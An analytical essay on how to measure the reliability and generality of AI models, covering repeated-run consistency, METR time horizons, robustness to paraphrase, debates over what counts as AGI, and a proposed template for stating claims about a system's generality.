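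*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, 2026) is the most thorough recent study of repeated attempts. It tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest of which include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing and handling files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. Each model tried every task five times, with the deliberate randomness in its word choice turned off where possible.

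Even so, models often solved a task on one run and failed it on another. They tended to choose the same kinds of actions each time but in a different order. Their overall reliability score, which also covers robustness and how well a model predicts its own success, improved only slightly over the 24 months. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately from accuracy. For each task, they take the share of successful runs, $\hat p$, and calculate $(2\hat p - 1)^2$. The score is 1 if every run has the same result and close to 0 if about half succeed, so an agent that fails every time also scores 1. Smaller models often scored at least as well as larger ones. The researchers suggest this is because larger models have more ways to approach a task, but some of the smaller models' consistency may come from failing consistently. Pass^k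 avoids this problem because it counts only successes.

### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, combines difficulty with reliability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks on which a model has a 50% success rate. METR timed experts on the same tasks and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

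Horizons shrink sharply if a model has to succeed more often. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's estimates for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. METR assumes that the chance of success falls along a logistic curve as the logarithm of task length increases. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

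The two estimates for GPT-5 imply that β is about 0.8. Extending the curve gives much shorter horizons at higher success rates:

| Required success rate | GPT-5's horizon | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 25 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 90% | 9 minutes | Extended curve |
| 99% | About 30 seconds | Extended curve |

The last row is only an illustration, because a few faulty tasks would keep any model below 99%, however short the tasks were. But the table shows why "can do two-hour tasks" was a misleading summary of GPT-5 for anyone who needed dependable results.

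The 50% success rate also refers to a group of tasks, not to repeated attempts at one task. A model could reach it by solving half of the two-hour tasks every time or by solving all of them half the time, and distinguishing these cases requires running each task repeatedly.

Later models have much longer time horizons, but METR has had trouble measuring them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about 5 hours for Opus 4.5. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model had nearly saturated the test. Many of the human times for the longest tasks were guessed rather than measured.

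### Rewording the task

The best models now handle reworded mathematics problems well, but agents seem more sensitive to wording. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task's instructions, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription". They divided each model's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the original wording. This ratio varied a lot between models and was only modestly better for the newest ones.

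The models handled technical faults much better than paraphrases. The researchers made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and in a separate test they changed the names and format of the tools' data. Most models were nearly as accurate as before in both tests. This difference is odd, but developers may have trained agents heavily on recovering from errors.

The ratio can both miss and exaggerate the effect of wording. If a paraphrase makes a model fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, its accuracy is unchanged and the ratio is 1. But the researchers cap the ratio at 1, so lucky runs on the paraphrases can't cancel out unlucky ones, and a model unaffected by wording would average slightly less than 1.

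Evaluators also need repeated runs to interpret changes in individual results. If a model has a 90% chance of solving a task, two attempts with identical wording will have different results 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If evaluators reword every question and 18% of the results change, they have therefore found no effect of wording. They should run the original wording at least twice and count only the changes beyond the number they see between identical runs.

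### Are the gaps closing?

The answer depends partly on how one measures a gap. OpenAI's agents improved on both of these groups of research tasks during 2026:

| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The gap between the groups grew from 10 percentage points to 11, but it narrowed in relative terms, as the success rate on longer tasks rose from 57% of the rate on shorter tasks to 76%. The gains in both groups may overstate how much the models improved because, as The Rundown AI points out, the mix of tasks changed and researchers may have become better at choosing what to give the agents.

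Some of the weakest results have improved faster than the strongest, if only because the strongest had little room to improve. In the Foundation's standard harness, the best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in November. On evaluation design, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. But on TASTE, the newer models did no better than Fable 5 did in August.

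This progress is easy to underestimate because researchers keep making new tests of whatever models still do badly. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks get more attention when top models score poorly on them. The lowest score in a current comparison may therefore stay low for years even if every weakness disappears within months. To measure whether weak areas are catching up, evaluators have to keep testing the same set of tasks.

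Consistency between attempts has improved more slowly. In the Princeton study, models became noticeably better at stating how confident they should be and at obeying rules, but hardly more consistent. METR's figures for 2025 weakly support this. From o3 to GPT-5, the 50% horizon grew by about half, from 92 to 137 minutes, while the 80% horizon grew by a quarter, from 20 to 25. But the estimates are uncertain, and two models aren't enough to establish a trend.

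Higher accuracy could still bring rapid gains in reliability later. If a model's chance of success on every task rises from 80% to 90%, its chance of eight successes in a row rises from 17% to 43%. At 99%, it reaches 92%. When a model is already right most of the time, removing its last few random failures makes a much bigger difference to someone who depends on it than to its benchmark score.

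## Should a system's weakest results limit what is claimed for it?

A model can help to solve open problems in mathematics and still fall short of an ordinary employee's standard at office work. Its developers will probably want to describe it by its best results, or by an average that hides the worst ones. The argument for letting the weak results limit a claim of generality has four steps:

1. Calling a system generally intelligent means saying that it reaches some level on all or nearly all of a wide range of tasks.
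2. Its average can be high while this is false, because high scores make up for low ones.
3. For any given share of tasks, the highest level at which the claim is true is the consistent level.
4. The claim should therefore go no higher than the consistent level.

Steps 2 and 3 are arithmetic, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject step 1, for example by defining AGI as a high average or as an ability to learn. Replacing "nearly all" with "most" lowers the share to just over half, so the argument still applies, but the limit is near the median instead of near the minimum.

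### Where the demand for consistency comes from

In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1973), Allen Newell complained that psychologists kept explaining separate experiments with separate small theories, which never added up to an account of the mind. One of his remedies was to build a single system that could do many tasks, such as all the parts of a standard intelligence test. Such a system would have to reuse the same machinery across tasks, instead of starting afresh with a new program for each one. Newell wanted to improve theories of human thought, not to set a threshold for AGI, but his reasoning also explains why ten specialised programs with high scores don't amount to one general system.

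The forecasting site Metaculus asked when the first general AI system would be announced, and required one unified system to meet all of its criteria. A set of specialised programs joined together for the purpose would not count. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) summarises the criteria, which include a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, the robotic assembly of a model car, and high scores on difficult tests. On the academic exam MMLU, the system must score at least 75% in every subject as well as 90% overall.

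Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also treats consistency as part of AGI. In January 2025 he told Kantrowitz (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, 2025) that an AGI should have "pretty consistent, robust behavior across the board for all cognitive tasks". He has other requirements, such as inventing scientific hypotheses. A year later he called current systems "nowhere near" AGI, according to Fortune (2026). The Chinese news site The Paper reported that by October 2026 he expected AGI in two to three years, but he still defined it as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind.

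### What counts as "most tasks"?

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Hassabis's own company, is the best-known attempt to grade AGI. It rates systems by how well they perform compared with people, and separately labels them narrow or general. An Emerging system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A Competent system is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an Expert one reaches the 90th percentile, an Exceptional one reaches the 99th, and a Superhuman one is better than everyone.

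Morris and colleagues rate a general system by its minimum performance over "most tasks", so a few brilliant results can't raise its level. In September 2023, they rated ChatGPT as Emerging because it was Competent at short essays and simple coding but not at most other tasks.

They leave the required share open. In one passage, a system that passes the majority of a future AGI benchmark can be assumed to have the level in question. In another, the share will be "a very high percentage" but probably not 100%. They also write that to show a system is not an AGI at some level, one need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. These standards could give very different verdicts. Suppose a system reaches the 90th percentile on 60 tasks out of 100, the median on another 25, and neither on the last 15:

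| Share of tasks required | Highest level earned |
|---|---|
| More than half | Expert |
| 80% | Competent |
| 90% | Emerging at most |

Morris and colleagues call the share of tasks a system should have to pass an open research question. They sensibly suggest making the share matter less by letting testers keep adding new tasks until the only failures left are too unusual to be important.

Other researchers object to the two-way split between narrow and general. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) use five levels of generality, the highest covering the whole range of human cognitive tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that these levels depend on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied the tasks are. The levels describe a moderately broad system better than the two-way split does, but someone still has to decide what counts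 as mastering a task.

In March 2026, DeepMind researchers including Morris proposed a more detailed test in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026). They divide thinking into ten faculties, including attention, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Evaluators would give a system and a large sample of people the same held-out tasks, then report the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty, with no overall score. The researchers write that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty clearly doesn't match the generality of human intelligence.

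This is stricter than "most tasks", but strong results can still hide weak ones within a faculty. Burnell and colleagues count both knowledge of facts and recall of particular events as memory, and the simplest scoring method they mention combines all of a faculty's tasks. A model that knew far more facts than anyone but forgot every conversation might then score above average on memory. Several faculties also lack good tests. The gaps Burnell and colleagues list include metacognition (knowing what one knows), attention, learning and social cognition.

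### People are uneven too

Morris and colleagues do not require a system to succeed at 100% of tasks, partly because nobody is good at everything, so it would be unfair to deny that a machine is general because it has weaknesses. But their scale compares a system's performance on each skill only with that of adults who have the skill. Its English writing, for example, is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. Few people could match the median skilled adult in most fields, so a typical person would not qualify as a Competent AGI.

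Burnell and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Even so, few people would be above the median on all ten faculties. For a rough estimate, suppose that scores are normally distributed and that any two faculties have a correlation of 0.5, roughly the average correlation between mental tests. Each score then behaves like the difference between a random draw for that faculty and one draw shared by all ten. A person is above the median on everything only if the shared draw is the lowest of the eleven, which happens one time in eleven, so about 91% of people would fail this standard. On the same assumptions, a typical person's weakest faculty is at about the 14th percentile.

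A system's weakest results should therefore be compared with people's weakest results. A system whose lowest faculty was at the 20th percentile would be no more uneven than most people. Weak results still limit what can be claimed for a system, but the standard they have to meet is lower.

Percentiles also need checking against what the system can do. A person at the 14th percentile for memory still remembers what happened last week, but GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, a deficit no healthy person has.

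### Who chooses the tasks?

How well a consistent level measures a system depends on which tasks are tested, and both developers and critics have an interest in that choice. Developers can leave out whatever their system does badly, and critics can add odd tasks until it fails enough of them to lower its level.

The range of tasks expected of AGI has already narrowed once in a way that favours machines. Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. *Levels of AGI* also does not require physical tasks, and notes that machines lag behind on them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find this exclusion puzzling, since physical tasks are no harder to measure than others, and argue that it reflects a judgement about which abilities are valuable. They want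 more people to have a say in such choices.

Involving more people in choosing the tasks would make the choice more legitimate, but any list would still favour some systems over others, whether evaluators report an average or a consistent level. Evaluators can limit this bias by describing the range of tasks and choosing the specific ones before they see any results. Requiring a system to reach the claimed level on 90% of tasks instead of all of them also stops a critic from refuting the claim with a single strange example.

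### Gaps that are trivial or easy to repair

Some weaknesses hardly matter. The physicist Stephen Hawking could barely move, and nobody thought less of his intelligence. How much a weakness matters depends on how many other tasks it affects. A model that can't tell two perfumes apart is at a disadvantage in very few jobs, while one that forgets everything overnight will struggle with any project that lasts more than a day. Burnell and colleagues expect each of their ten faculties to matter for some real tasks, but acknowledge that researchers still have to show this.

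A missing ability may also be easy to supply. If a model is bad at arithmetic, its developers can give it a calculator, and it then seems petty to hold the weakness against it. Burnell and colleagues agree that evaluators should generally test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together and customers use them together. They would give the same tools to the people the system is compared with.

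Tools can change what a test measures, however. A system that looks up historical dates is showing that it can search, not that it remembers them, which matters little if the claim is about answering history questions but a lot if it is about memory. Whoever makes the claim should also test the repaired system, because the repair may help only on the task that exposed the gap.

### Strengths matter more to users

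For many purposes the weakest result is irrelevant. DeepMind's AlphaFold only predicts the shapes of proteins, and *Levels of AGI* rates it as Superhuman. Biologists who use it don't need it to do anything else. A company that wants proofs should choose the model that is best at proofs.

All this is true, but a developer can say that a system is superb at mathematics, or worth a great deal of money, without claiming that it is general. The distinction also matters for safety. Morris and colleagues warn that a system might become expert in chemical engineering before it learns to reason well about ethics. Its strengths could make such a system dangerous even if the level it reached consistently across tasks was low.

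The weaker results become important once users can't choose which tasks to give the system, as when an employer wants a general assistant.

### LeCun and Hassabis on whether generality exists

Some researchers think the discussion rests on a mistake. On a podcast in December 2025, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called general intelligence "complete BS". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes the public argument that followed.

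LeCun said that people use the term "AGI" to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. One of his examples was chess, which people are terrible at compared with machines because we can't hold enough possible moves in memory.

Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that the brain's architecture could in theory learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He thought it more remarkable that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all.

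Hassabis is right that a system can be general without being the best at everything. But his theoretical sense of "general" doesn't help identify an AGI, because he applied it to today's AI models as well as to brains, and a month later he said these models were nowhere near AGI. Consistency was among the things he said they lacked.

LeCun objects mainly to the terminology. Even if human abilities are narrow and peculiar, a machine either matches people on nearly all of them or it doesn't. The argument for a limit needs a stated range of tasks, but that range need not cover every possible task. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes LeCun's complaint more formally, pointing out that "human-level" refers to no standard set of tasks and that people fail at some tasks that are trivial for machines, such as arithmetic with huge numbers. This is a good reason to specify the range of tasks.

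The psychologist Alison Gopnik also denies that general intelligence exists. Her reason, she told Scientific American, is that different abilities can be in tension. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. If machines face similar trade-offs, raising a system's weakest results may lower some of its best ones.

LeCun and several co-authors later proposed replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". The Decoder reports that they consider definitions such as Hassabis's either impossible to measure or inconsistent. Nobody can test every cognitive ability, but a sample of tasks can support a claim about most abilities.

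### Has AGI already arrived?

In a February 2026 comment in Nature, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks conclude that current language models have general intelligence. They use a common definition of the term, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do.

In Erika Johnson's account for their university, Chen and colleagues argue that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject or a humanlike mind, since no person has the first two and the third is an accident of evolution. They consider three tiers of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The next includes gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They say that leading models have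 reached the two lower tiers, and that few people ever reach the highest.

They also argue that we judge other people by what they say and do, so we should judge machines the same way. In passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they write that no single test is decisive and that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary".

Chen and colleagues argue convincingly against demanding perfection, but their step from impressive examples to "almost all" tasks is weak. An olympiad medal, like a bar exam result, is weaker evidence of general ability in a model than in a person, and a model may win one and still be unable to take useful notes at a meeting. To support their definition, they would need results on a broad sample of ordinary tasks as well as on the hardest ones. Any exact threshold is arbitrary, but that is a reason to report results at several thresholds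 rather than to omit one.

In response to the Daily Nous post, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that how an answer came about is relevant evidence, because a large enough table of stored replies could pass any typed test without being intelligent. He compared the problem to judging whether fruit is real, where a glance is enough in an ordinary grocer's but not if you know that many people have been making imitations. The comparison fits tuned benchmarks well, since developers work hard to produce the answers that tests reward. This should make us ask for more evidence from machines, but Maudlin's argument doesn't show that no amount would be enough.

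Another commenter, Daniel Story, pointed out that Chen and colleagues are inconsistent in defining general intelligence by what humans can do while calling it bias to require any tasks that involve a body. They could have restricted the definition to tasks that don't involve one. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the comment, criticizes a similar slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", a term that has its own history.

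In *AI and the human mind*, one of two replies in Nature, Vannacci (2026) argues that we have to credit people with intelligence because we don't fully know how their minds work, whereas we know that language models work by predicting text. He thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do. But knowing that a model predicts text doesn't tell us which problems it can solve. By his standard, people would also no longer count as intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely.

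Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations, and that benchmark scores are poor evidence of it because developers train for the tests. They cite an experiment in which models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often matched, but people withheld judgement when the evidence was thin, while models tended to answer confidently even when told that the evidence was uncertain. If models and people judge in such different ways, their agreement on the tested cases is weak evidence that they will agree on new ones.

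Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite a forecast that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% in ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms had earned meaningful returns from it. Firms can be slow to make use of a capable system, so neither figure is strong evidence about ability. They also play down AI proofs of open problems as quick recombinations of known techniques. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis later in 2026 makes it hard to keep treating such results as minor. It doesn't affect their point about reliability, because a single proof shows only what a system can do at its best.

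### Two meanings of "ceiling"

When people say that weak results put a ceiling on AI, they may mean that those results limit what anyone can honestly claim for a particular system, which has been the subject so far. That limit applies to any uneven system, even one that is improving fast. They may instead mean that progress has reached a plateau, with the best results rising from one system to the next while the consistent level stays the same. Researchers can only find a plateau by testing several systems on the same tasks.

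In Fourati's analysis, the average rose from GPT-4 to GPT-5 while the harmonic mean stayed at zero. This looks like a small example of a plateau, but two models are too few to establish one, and weak results can change quickly, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores did during 2026.

A lasting plateau would show that whatever developers had been doing was not helping with the weakest tasks. It would not by itself show that their method could never succeed, since there are several possible causes:

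| Possible cause of a plateau | What evaluators would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Developers neglected the weak tasks | Scores rise once developers work on them |
| Test makers kept replacing solved tasks with harder ones | Scores on the original tasks have risen |
| The harness withholds something, such as memory | Scores rise in another harness |
| Abilities trade off against each other | Training on weak tasks lowers other scores |
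| The method can't learn these tasks | Even heavy, well-designed training barely helps |

Only the last two causes count against the method, and even then a modest change may fix the problem. The Atari programs that kept failing at the same few games had reached a real plateau, but Agent57 later learned those games by trial and error, so the plateau didn't show that machines couldn't learn them that way.

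LeCun believes that language models will hit a wall of the last kind. To test this, researchers would need tasks that people manage easily but that models still fail after developers have seriously tried to teach them. If the consistent level instead rises because developers repair one weakness after another, the method may still be no better at tasks that nobody has worked on.

### How to word a claim

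Anyone who claims that a system is general could put the claim in this form:

> On [range of tasks], the system reaches [level] on at least [share] of tasks, in [success rate] of attempts, after [preparation], using [harness].

The range of tasks a claim covers should be definite enough for someone else to draw tasks from it. No list of all intellectual tasks exists, but evaluators could list every request that an accounting office received last year. If they draw 29 tasks at random from that list and the system reaches the required level on all of them, they can be 95% confident that it would do so on at least 90% of the list. To be equally confident about at least 99% of the list, they would need 299 tasks without a failure.

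The success rate shows whether the system reaches the level reliably or only occasionally. "Preparation" should cover any training on similar tasks that the developer knows of and is willing to disclose, and whether the developer chose the best of several versions. The entry for the harness should also mention any help from people during the task. A claim that leaves one of these blank may still be true, but readers should assume the less favorable possibility.

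### An example: Claude Fable 5.2 as "Jagged AGI"

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, Ethan Mollick, who writes a popular newsletter on AI, asked whether it was an AGI. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, answers that it is "almost" one, or a "Jagged AGI". He is unusually careful to say what he means by AGI: an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. His definition fills in half of the form:

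| Part of the claim | What the definition specifies |
|---|---|
| Range | Intellectual tasks people can do with a computer |
| Level | As good as most human experts |
| Share | Most tasks |
| Success rate | Nothing |
| Preparation | Nothing |
| Harness | Nothing |

The range is narrower than the name suggests. Mollick points out that it leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most jobs, where using a computer is only one of many tasks.

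"Most" is a lenient standard, since a system could fall short of experts on 49% of tasks and still qualify. Mollick is stricter than his definition and says only "almost", because Fable 5.2 still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. A list of whole tasks can hide this unevenness. For example, a report may be excellent except for one bad judgement that makes it useless, and a grader has to decide whether it passes.

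His evidence is his own experience with the model before its launch. In one example, he asked it to make something impressive for his readers, and from that single request it produced a video with a twist ending, which he rates at about the level of a human expert. The video shows what the model can do at its best, with a user who has years of practice at writing prompts. In Hong's trial at Epoch AI, by contrast, Fable 5.2 fell short of the standard for employees. But Epoch's tasks are also a small and particular selection, so they can't show that the model falls short on most computer work.

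The claim would fit this evidence if it read, "On self-contained intellectual tasks at a computer, Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes matches human experts at the first attempt, when an experienced user gives the instructions, after training that outsiders can't inspect." That version still doesn't give the share of tasks or the success rate. Evaluators could estimate both by drawing 50 tasks at random from the recent computer work of experts in several professions. The model would do each task several times, and other experts would compare its results with the originals without knowing which were the model's. The model would have to match the experts reliably on at least 32 of the 50 tasks to support Mollick's "most" with 95% confidence, and on at least 49 to support a claim of 90%.
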